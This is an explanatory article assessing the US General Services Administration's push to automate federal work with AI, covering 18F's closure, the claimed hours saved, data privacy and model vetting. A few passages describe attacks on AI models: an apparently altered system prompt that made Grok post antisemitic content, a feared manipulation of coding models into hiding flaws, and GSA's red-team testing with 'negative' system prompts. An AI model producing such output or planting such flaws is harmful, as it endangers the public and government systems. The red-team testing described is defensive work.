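# Criticism and assessment of the US General Services Administration's push to automate federal work with AI

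## What GSA set out to automate and who objected

The General Services Administration (GSA) acts as landlord, buyer and tech support for other US government agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Fired GSA 18F employees appeal to have jobs reinstated* (2025). GSA says it manages about 360 million square feet of rentable space and oversees more than $116 billion in federal contracts, in *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. Since early 2025 its leaders have promoted AI chatbots, automation and discounted AI contracts across the government while cutting their own workforce. Former government technologists, civic-tech and privacy groups, procurement scholars, auditors and members of Congress have criticised the programme, which GSA has defended.

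GSA's decisions affect agencies across the government. A department that wants an AI model can buy it at a price GSA negotiated, test it on a platform GSA runs and rely on a security review from FedRAMP, the GSA-run programme that checks cloud services before agencies use them. In June 2026 GSA also published a handbook showing other agencies' executives how to automate repetitive work. Other agencies therefore share the benefit of a good price and the harm from a weak contract term or a careless check.

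Before 2025 the government had two well-known teams of in-house technologists, both created in 2014. One was 18F, named after GSA's address at 18th and F Streets, which was part of GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS) and helped agencies build and buy software for a fee. The other was the United States Digital Service (USDS), a White House team whose first big job was repairing healthcare.gov after it crashed at launch. On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed USDS the United States DOGE Service, and it became the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk informally led. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) reports that DOGE fired about a third of one USDS designer's colleagues by email on 14 February. Later that month 21 more staff resigned, saying they would not use their skills to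 "dismantle critical public services".

### The February 2025 meeting

Thomas Shedd became director of TTS on 24 January 2025, after eight years as an engineer at Musk's company Tesla. At a staff meeting in early February, he presented what became known as GSA's "AI-first strategy". 404 Media's *‘Things Are Going to Get Intense’* gives the fullest account, drawing on audio of the whole meeting.

Shedd wanted to give every agency AI coding agents, programs that write software with limited human direction. He also wanted to store contracts centrally, first within GSA and then more broadly, so that the government could analyse them together. He expected automation to take over work as the workforce shrank. Because many programmes would have to continue after the people had left, he saw the cuts as a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". He told the staff that demand for TTS's skills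 would rise sharply.

The argument about shrinkage matters most for what followed. In that argument, the staff cuts come first and the technology follows. But staff leave on a fixed date, and the software to replace them may not exist by then or may do only part of their work.

One employee, who spoke to 404 Media anonymously, described the reaction of 18F and TTS as almost unanimously negative. The employee worried mainly that AI-written code might introduce vulnerabilities into government systems, either by accident or because an adversary had found a way to plant them. This worry is reasonable, but it was a prediction about tools that TTS had not yet released. The employee also distrusted the idea of training coding agents on federal contracts while Musk's companies held billions of dollars' worth of them. This objection has weaker support, because Shedd's quoted remarks describe the contract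 store as a separate project meant for analysis, and the claim that the agents would learn from contracts comes from 404 Media's paraphrase and from the employee. Staff at the meeting also objected that a proposal to connect Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, to other agencies' records was illegal.

### The tools, 2025 to 2026

Before 2025, GSA already had an AI sandbox, a closed environment for trying out models. Its staff had also spent several months on a chatbot before DOGE sped up its release, according to a Wired report that FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* cites. The chatbot, GSAi, reached 1,500 workers in early March 2025 and the whole agency later that month. It was a writing aid, much more modest than what Shedd had described a month before the launch. An employee types a request and gets back text from one of several models, including ones from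 Anthropic and Meta. At launch, GSAi could not consult GSA's internal knowledge bases, and an agency official told FedScoop that it was not for making official decisions. The official also said GSA was measuring the tool by how many people adopted it rather than by hours or workers saved.

OneGov, which followed in April 2025, is a buying strategy under which GSA negotiates technology deals for the whole government as if it were one customer. Employees at other agencies may see a product such as ChatGPT on their work computers because OneGov let their agency get it cheaply. By April 2026 GSA had struck more than two dozen such deals with AI developers and ordinary software firms, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). Many were short. By August 2026 GSA had agreed to extend some of them, according to Robles's *OneGov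 savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). In September it reached a new agreement with OpenAI that runs through 2028 and charges by use, according to Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026).

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform that offers other agencies roughly what GSAi offered GSA's own staff, plus additional features. Users can chat with models, generate code and summarise documents at no cost to their agency, and managers get dashboards of usage. At launch, GSA presented USAi as a place to compare models before buying one. This ties it closely to OneGov, because an agency can try a model on the platform and then buy it through a OneGov deal. Code generation is the launch feature closest to Shedd's coding agents, but writing a passage of code on request is a much smaller task than writing software for a whole department.

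GSA's million hours challenge is a target to move one million hours of the agency's own work from manual, low-value tasks to more useful ones during fiscal years 2026 and 2027 (October 2025 to September 2027), according to MeriTalk. Managers first ask whether they can eliminate a task, then whether they can simplify it, and then whether they can automate it, so an hour can count towards the million without any use of AI. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said in April 2026 that the aim was to "not replace people", though he added that the freed time helped with the agency's "workforce challenges" after a year of losing staff. By June he was reporting about 900,000 hours in all, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). Within about a year, GSA had moved from counting users to counting hours, which are much harder to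 measure.

### The closure of 18F

GSA closed 18F less than four weeks after Shedd told TTS staff how badly the government would need them. The dismissal notices were dated 28 February 2025. Shedd emailed staff at 1 a.m. the next day to say that the office was "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. Two of those dismissed said about 90 people lost their jobs, while a GSA employee put the number closer to 85. The dismissed staff went on leave immediately and were to be formally separated in 60 days.

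Shedd's email cited a presidential order on layoffs and a GSA memo against "non-essential consulting". The second reason fits badly, because GSA defined such consulting as work that merely produces a report, research, coaching or the like. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* observed that 18F plainly did more. For instance, 18F had helped the IRS build Direct File, a free online tax filing system.

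Later in March, a GSA spokesperson gave a financial reason in response to questions for The Intercept's *Musk Is Firing Federal Workers Who Prevent Bloated Tech Contracts*. GSA expected 18F to recover its full costs from the fees it charged client agencies. The spokesperson said that 18F had fallen short year after year since 2014, most recently by $18 million, and that private firms could have done the same work for less.

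In 2016 GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal but independent auditor, found that 18F had lost more than $31 million in a little over two years. GSA OIG (2016) blamed inaccurate financial projections, fast hiring and the time staff spent on work they could not bill. Federal News Network also recounts early audits that found 18F had broken federal and GSA rules, and a 2023 finding that it had misled agencies about whether Login.gov met a federal identity standard. The same article credits 18F with winning back some of its clients' trust in about its last four years, and GSA had celebrated the team's 455 completed projects on its tenth anniversary.

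The former staff dispute what the $18 million means. One of them told The Intercept that GSA set both 18F's rate of $250 an hour and the sum it had to recover, and that this sum was meant to fund work across the wider agency. If that is right, 18F could miss its target without losing money on its own projects. In their later legal appeal, the former staff claim only that 18F's work "mostly paid for itself", which concedes some shortfall. Resolving the dispute would require 18F's accounts with the agency's overhead separated out. Even a deficit would not explain why GSA closed the team instead of shrinking it. Musk had announced on his social network on 1 February, a month before GSA acted, that 18F was "deleted".

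Three former employees gave The Intercept another explanation, that Musk targeted 18F because it restrained spending on technology vendors. They were inferring a motive, and the timing alone cannot prove it. Whatever the motive, GSA lost expertise. 18F employed procurement specialists and had written a guide to vetting technology suppliers, and GSA dismissed the team weeks before the agency began negotiating for the whole government with some of the world's largest suppliers.

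On 28 May 2025 five former 18F staff, on behalf of about 80 others, appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. Newsday noted that Trump had recently fired the board's chairwoman. In their *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), the former staff ask for their jobs back with full pay. On procedure, they argue that an agency must decide on a layoff itself and for a valid reason, but that GSA acted at the direction of Musk, DOGE and two White House-aligned offices, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). They also say GSA limited the layoff so narrowly to 18F that its staff could not compete for comparable posts, and then advertised similar jobs within about thirty days.

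The appellants also allege retaliation. They believe they lost their jobs for their perceived politics, for supporting diversity programmes and for resisting DOGE's demands for access to sensitive systems. They say that Shedd asked for full administrative access to TTS systems on 10 February, and that staff objected that neither he nor the DOGE personnel who wanted the same access had gone through the required vetting. AI is not among the grounds of the appeal, but FedScoop's *Former 18F employees file appeal of DOGE firings* quotes a public statement in which the former staff argued that their interrupted projects were the kind of modernisation DOGE claimed to want.

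The appeal was still before the board on 1 March 2026, when 18F (2026) marked the anniversary of the closure, and no decision has come to light since. A ruling may take a long time. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that the MSPB had declined to rule on nearly half of one large class of cases since regaining its quorum, often because one of its two members had stepped aside. In July 2026 OPM, one of the offices the 18F staff accuse, finalised rules that move several types of appeal from the board to OPM itself (Wagner, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, 2026). It is unclear whether the rules apply to the 18F case, which began fourteen months earlier.

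MeriTalk reported that the OIG's plan for fiscal year 2026 included its own review of whether GSA had properly closed out 18F's agreements with client agencies. The review could show what happened to the unfinished projects and their funding, but it would not test GSA's reasons for closing 18F. The fiscal year ended in September 2026, and no result is known.

### Critics and defenders

Many people who object to DOGE also object to GSA's AI programme, but the two complaints need different evidence. The case against DOGE concerns who gave the orders, whom it fired and which systems its people entered. The evidence for that case includes the USDS resignations, the 18F appeal and an 18-month audit of DOGE's handling of data at other agencies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026)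 reports that four agencies gave the auditors incomplete information and two did not engage at all, so GAO could not be sure that the public's data had been safe. That is a serious finding about DOGE, but it is almost no evidence of whether USAi protects what its users type.

The criticisms of the AI programme would apply even without DOGE. Critics question whether the tools do the work of departed staff, whether GSA protects government data and vets the models properly, and whether cheap introductory contracts leave agencies dependent on their suppliers. GSAi is partly a subject of both this dispute and the one over DOGE, because GSA's own staff helped build it and DOGE rushed its release.

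Former government technologists know how agencies build software and where their contracts go wrong. Those from 18F and USDS had mostly left before USAi opened, so they know more about what GSA lost than about how its new tools perform. Civic-tech and privacy groups know the law on personal data and can read GSA's published rules, but they work from outside the agency. Procurement scholars can compare the AI deals with earlier government deals with software companies. Members of Congress can demand documents and ask GAO to investigate.

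The OIG can see more of GSA's records than any of the other critics, and it does not take sides. It exposed 18F's losses, and it also found that TTS had broken federal hiring requirements, as FedScoop's *GSA tech services arm violated hiring rules, misused recruitment incentives, watchdog says* reported. Not all the critics want the programme stopped. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that when GSA issued its contract terms for AI purchases in autumn 2026, some of the people who had commented on them earlier were relieved but still worried about how the terms would work in practice.

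The programme's main defenders are the officials who run it. Stephen Ehikian, GSA's acting administrator when GSAi came out, compared the arrival of generative AI to giving every worker a personal computer. Lynch has overseen automation and championed the agency's AI strategy since becoming deputy administrator in January 2026. These officials have usage data and internal accounts that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in reporting success. When Shedd moved to a fraud-prevention post in February 2026, GSA credited him with "drastically reducing operating costs" at TTS but gave no figure. Lynch has claimed that GSA is no slower now that it is smaller. Yet *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the agency's buying arm was aiming to hire 1,000 people.

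## Replacing staff hours with AI

GSA cut its staff before it had tools that could do their work. Critics therefore charge that the agency is using AI as an excuse for the layoffs. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, suggested that a custom chatbot could help justify the firings by making the remaining workers more productive. Critics also charge that GSA is using AI to cover the work that the remaining staff can't handle after the cuts.

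The claim that AI is an excuse for staff cuts concerns motive and is hard to prove. GSA's own handbook for other agencies supports the claim that AI is a patch for the lost staff. The *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026) praises agencies for "right-sizing their workforces" and adds that they "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources".

### Skinner's argument

In *On GSAi*, John Skiles Skinner (2025), a technologist whom DOGE dismissed, argues that the chatbot cannot do the lost jobs and that its promoters do not want it to. He worked from November 2023 to January 2024 on the sandbox that became GSAi. He writes that it was meant to let government software developers try AI tools safely and find out whether they were useful. He has first-hand knowledge of that purpose and of his team's awareness of the technology's limits. He also says that nobody from the new administration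 wrote any of GSAi's code, but he could know this directly only up to his dismissal.

Much of Skinner's case rests on a demonstration at GSA headquarters on 20 March 2025, after he had lost his job. He does not explain how he saw it. Ehikian, then GSA's acting administrator, asked GSAi to write a website. Skinner says it produced a page headed "Welcome to Our Company" that did not comply with federal law. Ehikian then asked for a plan to rewrite the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government buying, and got something generic and unusable. Skinner quotes one viewer's reaction: "if this is the tool meant to replace us, thank God". But a one-line request tends to produce a generic answer, so the episode is better evidence of how GSA's leaders understood the tool than of what a skilled user could do with it.

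Skinner noticed how often GSA's leaders came back to contracts, and he inferred that the firings and the AI were both meant to take people out of evaluating contracts, so that public money would flow to technology companies automatically. He presents this as a belief, and allows that he may simply have watched "the worst software deployment of my career".

Some later events fit part of his theory. Less than four weeks after the demonstration, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the FAR within 180 days. The GSA Office of Inspector General's (2025) *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* notes that ordinary amendments take about 16 months on average. Nolan also reported that DOGE hoped eventually to use GSAi to analyse contracts and procurement data. But neither rewriting the rules nor analysing contracts means letting software award them. In the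 playbook's main contracting example, a bot gathers records about a bidder and a human contracting officer still does the evaluation. By November 2026, GSA was also setting out to hire 1,000 people for its buying arm, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of removing people from contracting.

Skinner's claims about what GSAi could do in March 2025 are better supported. In a Wired report that Nolan summarised, one employee who had used it called it "about as good as an intern", with "generic and guessable answers". This is evidence against the idea that GSAi could cover for the people who left that spring. But it is one anonymous opinion about models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the tools GSA's staff use now.

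### GSA's reply and its method

GSA's leaders deny that they are replacing anyone. In July 2025, Ehikian said the tools were about ending drudgery, not "eliminating workers", according to Government Executive's *GSA plans to optimize operations following cost-cutting, agency head says*. Lynch said in April 2026 that the aim was to "not replace people". In the same talk, Washington Technology reported, he described GSA Labs, a program in which 30 employees work in small teams on top of their day jobs. GSA had asked its senior leaders which problems they "just don't have the staff" to solve. So Lynch can sincerely deny that AI is replacing people while using automation to make up for a staff shortage.

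The playbook sets out the method, called Eliminate, Optimize and Automate, in three phases. The first phase takes about four weeks. An agency assembles a group of executives, managers and front-line staff, sets goals and looks for wasteful work. The group can follow a process from start to finish, survey employees or begin with known problems such as audit findings. Experts then check that each problem is real and that fixing it is feasible and worth the effort.

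The second phase takes about eight weeks. The team maps each process task by task and asks whether the agency can drop any steps. The people affected get two meetings, of no more than two hours each, to raise concerns and decide. If a step has to stay, the team tries to simplify it or standardize it across offices. Automation is for repetitive, rule-based work, and it usually comes last because automating an inefficient process preserves the inefficiency. Before choosing software, the team considers whether the data have a consistent structure and whether any decision needs human judgement.

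In the final phase, developers build and test the automation. Security and privacy staff review it, and the employees who will use it get a chance to approve it. GSA advises agencies to ask the people in charge of the process periodically, for example once a year, whether the change delivered what it was supposed to.

One example of the work GSA has in mind is the check a contracting officer makes before awarding a contract. The officer must confirm that the bidder is a responsible company by looking it up in two government databases and summarising the results. A bot could do both steps. GSA projects that this would save officers a total of 4,000 hours a year, for 160 hours of development work. The technique, called robotic process automation, uses software to repeat fixed steps across several programs. It is older and simpler than a chatbot and does not need generative AI.

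Parts of the playbook seem to conflict with Lynch's assurance. Its sample goals include targets for reducing staff and contractors, and its featured example is GSA's own finance office, which shrank by 24%, from 450 to 343 full-time posts, between 2018 and 2020. GSA froze hiring there for 24 months and did not replace people who left, but nobody in this account was dismissed to make way for a bot. Meanwhile the office dropped unneeded reports, removed redundant reviews and built more than 20 bots. By GSA's figures, the share of funds it certified on time rose from 87.7% to 95.9%, and its employee survey scores rose from 66% to 88%.

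The same office struggled in 2025, when about 30% of its staff joined GSA's deferred resignation programme, a voluntary exit offer. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that many of them did not properly hand over their work because the programme moved so fast. Work for the annual financial audit ran late, and some of the office's internal checks broke down. The 2018–20 success is a single case, reported by GSA itself. Still, the contrast suggests that an office can shrink without much harm if it redesigns the work as people gradually leave, but that it gets into trouble if they leave before the redesign.

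### What the hours measure

GSA's claims about time saved have grown quickly. In July 2025, before the period for the million hours challenge began that October, Ehikian said that automating back-office work had saved more than 300,000 hours in six months. In April 2026 Lynch said GSA had "currently identified" about 400,000 hours of low-value work it could remove. Government Executive (2026) reported that GSA was "more than halfway" to the million at the start of June. Later that month Lynch cited about 400,000 hours from automation and another 500,000 from employees who had pointed out work that GSA could eliminate or improve, which add up to about 900,000.

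GSA officials described 400,000 hours as potential savings in April and 400,000 as actual savings in June. Either GSA took about two months to achieve almost exactly the savings it had identified, or its officials were not distinguishing potential savings from actual ones. The 500,000 hours may not involve AI at all. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* nevertheless credited AI with saving almost a million hours. Lynch's remarks, as Nextgov/FCW quoted them, support crediting AI with at most 400,000, and some of those hours may come from simple bots.

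To project savings, the playbook has teams multiply the number of people who perform a process by the average hours each spends on it per week, and then by 52. If 40 people each spent two hours a week on a task, automating it would count as saving 4,160 hours a year. The formula measures the time the old process took, so it doesn't subtract time spent checking the bot's output or fixing the bot when it fails. Multiplying by 52 also counts weeks when people don't work. The weekly hours may come from staff estimates, and GSA warns that survey answers can be "biased or incorrect".

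GSA has not explained whether it used this formula for the 900,000 hours. It did use estimates made before deployment for two older totals, which cover work it eliminated or improved between 2019 and 2025. A note in the playbook describes those totals as unaudited and as a way to decide which projects to pursue first. Rough estimates are reasonable for that purpose, but they are a much weaker basis for announcing results.

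The baseline is just as unclear. GSA estimates that the 190 or more automations it deployed between 2019 and 2025 saved over two million hours, an average of nearly 300,000 a year. Many of those automations are presumably still running. If GSA counts their work towards the 400,000 hours, much of that saving predates the million hours challenge and perhaps 2025. To show what the current programme has added, GSA would have to count new automations separately from old ones.

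Even so, 900,000 hours is not an absurd number. Spread over about 11,500 employees, it comes to roughly 80 hours each, or an hour and a half a week for a year. But no outside audit of the figure has come to light. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general's plans for fiscal year 2026 included a check on whether GSA accurately measures the savings from its OneGov contracts, but those savings are in money, not staff hours. *GSA's deputy administrator to depart government* (Konkel, 2026) reported on 30 September that Lynch was leaving, so someone else may have to account for the final total when the challenge ends in September 2027.

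### How much staff use the chatbot

GSA's claims about use are easier to check, because its own Office of Evaluation Sciences studied the chatbot's first weeks. *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs* analyses usage logs from 21 March to 25 April 2025. It also draws on an online survey, open to all staff in May and early June, and interviews with six respondents.

According to the logs, 3,959 employees, about 35% of the workforce, tried the chatbot at least once. The evaluators classified 24% of the workforce as having only tried it, 9% as using it weekly and 2% as using it at least daily. The median user sent six requests over the five weeks.

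The survey is weaker evidence because only 281 people answered, about 2.5% of the workforce, and frequent users were more likely to take part. A third of respondents named inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more, and a third named poor output. About half complained that it did not fit into their existing work. Users most often named saving time as its benefit, but the researchers did not measure how much time anyone saved. They also had no comparison group and no analysis plan fixing their methods in advance. The evaluation is therefore a fair record of early use, but it cannot show whether the chatbot made GSA more productive.

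In July 2025 Ehikian said that about half of GSA's employees used the chatbot on an average day. If so, daily use had grown from 2% to 50% in about three months. That is possible, since the logs cover only the launch, but a claim of such rapid growth needs published data to support it. He may have been counting differently, for example by including everyone who opened the tool or by adding users of Google's Gemini, which GSA had also given its staff.

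Lynch's June 2026 figure of 70%, up from around 15% when Trump returned to office, refers to people who "regularly" use AI. He did not define "regularly", and he was speaking of AI in general. Use has very likely grown a great deal since the launch, but someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email each week would count as a regular user and might save only a few minutes.

### Hours saved and posts lost

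If all 900,000 hours are real, the savings equal about 433 years of full-time work, at 2,080 paid hours a year (40 hours a week for 52 weeks). The Public Buildings Service, the GSA bureau that runs federal offices and courthouses, has lost more than 2,500 employees since January 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). Savings across all of GSA would therefore cover about 17% of a year's work by the employees this one bureau lost. The 400,000 hours from automation would cover about 8%.

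The comparison is only rough. Paid hours include holidays and leave, so the savings would replace somewhat more posts than the division gives. But if GSA built up the 900,000 hours over more than a year, they would replace fewer posts in any one year. Some of the lost employees' work may also have disappeared, since GSA was trying to give up buildings. Most important, the hours are not interchangeable, because the time an accountant saves on data entry does not supply a project manager for a building site in another city.

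GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026), the best evidence on the cuts, found that the Public Buildings Service shrank by about 45% between September 2024 and November 2025, from almost 5,700 people to just over 3,100. Officials told GAO they had done no workforce planning beforehand. They began analysing skills gaps only after the cuts, and in December 2025 they still did not know how many more people they needed.

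GAO interviewed five large agencies that occupy GSA's buildings, and most had felt the effects of GSA's staffing cuts. One could not give up unwanted space on schedule because GSA had fewer cost estimators. Another no longer knew whom to contact. The five are a small sample of GSA's more than one hundred tenants, and most of them also complained of slow or inconsistent service before 2025. GSA agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included proper workforce planning. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, reported early progress such as new performance goals and staff surveys, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says*.

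GAO also found that the bureau had paused its main survey of tenants' satisfaction by July 2025 and did not plan to restart it until December. This weakens Lynch's claim that GSA is no slower now that it is smaller, because the bureau went months without its main way of checking.

The GSA Office of Inspector General also found problems elsewhere in GSA. Some contractors waited up to five months for the buying arm to process contract changes. On one building project, the entire GSA team left, and the contractor had no contact details for their replacements. TTS, the technology arm that had housed 18F, lost 67% of its staff between January and October 2025. The inspector general warned more than a year ago that this loss and a history of weak financial and management controls put TTS at risk of wasting money and serving other agencies badly.

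The cuts also slowed GSA's work to secure its automation. In August 2024 the inspector general had called for stronger security in the agency's bot programme. GSA later asked for another year to finish the fixes because it had lost so many people.

Neither set of findings shows by itself that AI failed, because the auditors examined the effects of rapid cuts and did not compare offices that used AI with similar offices that did not. A fair test would measure, for example, how long an office takes to change a contract or release a building before and after it adopts an AI tool, while its staffing stays about the same.

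### Rehiring and reassignment

GSA began to reverse some of the cuts within months. In September 2025 the Public Buildings Service withdrew the layoff notices of 392 employees. In April 2026 its chief of staff told employees that it had approval for a new staffing plan, according to GlobeSt's *After mass firings GSA looks to rehire staff* (2026), which drew on a WIRED report. The plan gave priority to facilities management, acquisition and project management. These jobs involve site visits, negotiation and responsibility for contractors, which the bots in the playbook do not handle. In August current and former officials told Government Executive that the bureau still needed significant hiring to recover.

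The buying arm's plan to hire 1,000 people is more ambiguous. Robles reported that its new commissioner also wants to bring more of the government's purchasing into GSA and attract more customers. The arm might therefore need more people even if its tools work well. The plan favours entry-level recruits, who will take time to replace the experience lost in 2025.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Corcos, acting director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS) and a former member of DOGE, gave several employees two days to submit a résumé for "potential reassignment" elsewhere in GSA. According to *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* (Will, 2026), they could instead choose deferred resignation or, if eligible, early retirement, though TTS could refuse if it considered a post critical. GSA said the reassignments would make the best use of employees' skills.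 Corcos wrote in his email that other GSA offices were "eager to have qualified individuals in open roles", so the agency was offering technologists the option to leave while it had vacancies to fill.

In November GSA began requiring TTS staff to report by 6 p.m. each day on what they had done, what they would do next and what was in their way. Robles (2026) described the rule in *GSA brings back daily work reports, with threat of disciplinary action*, five months after GSA published a handbook that encouraged other agencies to eliminate unnecessary reports.

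## Government data and the vetting of AI models

A federal worker who pastes a memo into a chatbot copies government information into a system that GSA runs on commercial cloud services. The risk depends on who can read the copy, how long GSA keeps it and whether an AI company can train a model on it.

### What happens to a prompt

At first, GSA mostly relied on telling staff not to enter anything sensitive, which could protect data only as long as busy people complied. An earlier GSA directive had barred nonpublic information from prompts to language models. The launch memo for GSAi, quoted by Fortune (2025) from a Wired report, repeated the ban, which covered internal work products, emails and recordings, as well as personal data. Yet the same memo suggested using the chatbot to draft emails and summarise text. An employee who obeyed could summarise a published report but not an internal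 one, so the ban ruled out much of the work the tool was meant for.

By June 2026, GSA had become more permissive about personal data. Its staff were using USAi, and GSA (2026) published a privacy assessment of that use. An internal committee had approved the chatbot for drafting correspondence and summarising documents, and GSA accepted that both might involve personal details such as email addresses. It named oversharing by users as the main privacy risk, and it relies on training, on-screen warnings and short retention to limit it.

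GSA keeps its employees' raw prompts and the model's responses for 30 days, to fix faults and watch for security problems. It also keeps redacted copies for analysis and product improvement, and states no time limit for these. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, administrators at other agencies on the platform can access their own users' prompts, responses and uploads for a "limited period", after which the system deletes them.

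GSA's privacy policy and privacy assessment are hard to reconcile on whether AI companies see the prompts. GSA says in the policy that model vendors "do not have access to prompts, responses, or uploaded documents", but in the assessment it lists "AI service providers" among the recipients of prompts and responses, under contracts that forbid training on government data.

The explanation may be where the models run. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech* that GSA reached commercial models through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A prompt to an Anthropic model could therefore pass through Amazon's computers without Anthropic seeing it. But when Google hosts its own model, the developer and the host are the same company, so protecting the data depends much more on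 the contract.

In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman said that what an agency types into USAi stays private to that agency. But GSA studies which agencies use which tools, for what purposes and with how many users. Whitman also promised a public report on USAi's first six months, saying GSA owed the public "some transparency".

GSA administrators can produce reports on how often an individual uses the chatbot and what feedback that person gave. GSA says the system is not a surveillance tool and that these reports serve only security, support and administration. It also concludes that it need not publish a Privacy Act notice, because it does not "regularly" look up personal information by name or another identifier. That conclusion is debatable, since the duty to publish one depends on whether an agency retrieves records that way, and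 GSA can produce reports on individual users.

### Linked records and AI-written code

At the February 2025 staff meeting, Shedd proposed a more sensitive use of personal data, in which agencies such as Social Security would build secure connections that Login.gov could use to confirm identities and detect fraud. In 404 Media's recording, an employee called this illegal because the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. Shedd answered that users would consent. He added, "If we hit a roadblock, then we hit a roadblock," but said the team should still push forward.

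The employee stated the general rule correctly, although the act has exceptions. Proper consent would resolve the legal objection, but it would mean less in practice if people had to consent to get a benefit they needed. Shedd himself said the idea still needed clarifying. The exchange is evidence that he was ready to pursue a plan before settling its legal basis, but not that GSA broke the law.

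The TTS employee who objected to AI coding agents also worried that an attacker might expose the public's data by manipulating a model into writing deliberately confusing code that hid a flaw. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) lists first-draft code among the chatbot's uses and commits GSA to automated security scans before it deploys AI systems. Scans are good at finding familiar mistakes, but finding a well-hidden flaw may take an experienced reviewer, and TTS lost two-thirds of its staff in 2025.

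On 22 July 2025, U.S. senators wrote to Shedd, GSA chief information officer David Shive, and DOGE director Amy Gleason about AI.gov, a planned service that GSA and DOGE had said little about. The letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, covered both data sharing and AI-written code. The senators asked how GSA would protect personal data, test the service for errors and bias, and secure any part of it that AI had written. They also asked whether it would replace any federal employees.

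The senators asked for answers within six days, and no reply is publicly known. According to the press reports the senators cited, AI.gov would combine a chat assistant, a connection to several companies' models and a console for tracking use. USAi, which opened the following month, has all three, so the questions apply to it as well. GSA's privacy assessment, completed more than ten months after the deadline, contains answers to some of them.

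### FedRAMP and the case for speed

Before a federal agency uses a computer system, one of its officials has to accept the security risk. Under FedRAMP, reviewers check a cloud service against common security requirements, and other agencies can then reuse the results instead of repeating the work. In 2025 the programme launched a faster route called 20x, which GSA has used to review AI products.

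GSA defends 20x by arguing that federal workers should have the same tools as private companies without a long wait. Whitman's strategy promises shorter reviews "while maintaining rigorous security standards". Faster reviews can also help security, because employees who cannot get an approved chatbot may use an unapproved one. But the strategy gives no figures on whether faster reviews catch as many problems as slower ones.

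A common worry is that FedRAMP has too few people to work both quickly and carefully. The evidence is indirect because the overall cuts at TTS, which includes FedRAMP, do not show how many reviewers FedRAMP itself lost. Reviews might also need fewer people if they are more automated.

Another concern is that a company could get an earlier security review by offering the government a discount. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported in August 2025 that GSA was considering faster FedRAMP reviews for companies with OneGov deals.

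FedRAMP is also limited because its reviewers check only whether a cloud service protects the data it holds. A secure service can still host a model that gives false or hateful answers, so GSA needs a separate way to vet models. Its handling of one model became the most contested part of the programme.

### How GSA vetted Grok

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts after someone apparently changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. xAI apologised and blamed a code update. The same month, FedScoop reported that GSA's coders were looking at Grok, and sources said GSA had recently approved it for GSAi.

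Two House Democrats, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, wrote to GSA. According to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*, they feared that agencies might adopt Grok without the privacy and security checks the law required. They asked for GSA's communications with xAI, along with the names and financial disclosures of the people evaluating its models. FedScoop noted that AI tools do not automatically need FedRAMP approval, so using Grok without it would not necessarily break a rule. The request for financial disclosures addressed a potential conflict of interest, since Musk had recently helped to run DOGE and his company stood to gain from GSA's decision.

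Whitman described GSA's tests in August. A new safety team was red-teaming the models, or deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. The team ran each model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one and a "negative" one. It measured performance as well as harm, including hate speech. GSA approved models in families, and Whitman planned to take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to a safety board together. Varying the system prompt was sensible, because the system prompt had apparently caused Grok's posts in July. GSA's press office did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency also tested for misinformation.

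USAi opened that month without Grok. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI because of Grok's hateful posts. GSA replied that leaving a model out was not a final decision. On 25 September GSA (2025) announced a OneGov agreement that let agencies buy Grok, but FedScoop found that USAi still did not offer it.

A GSA official had told FedScoop that month that the safety team had tested Grok 4 and found it met the agency's guidelines. A coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen, which had asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in August to bar Grok from government, wrote again in October. According to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*, the coalition wanted OMB to suspend Grok until someone had fully checked it against a presidential order requiring truthful, neutral AI. It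 said GSA should at least publish its assessment.

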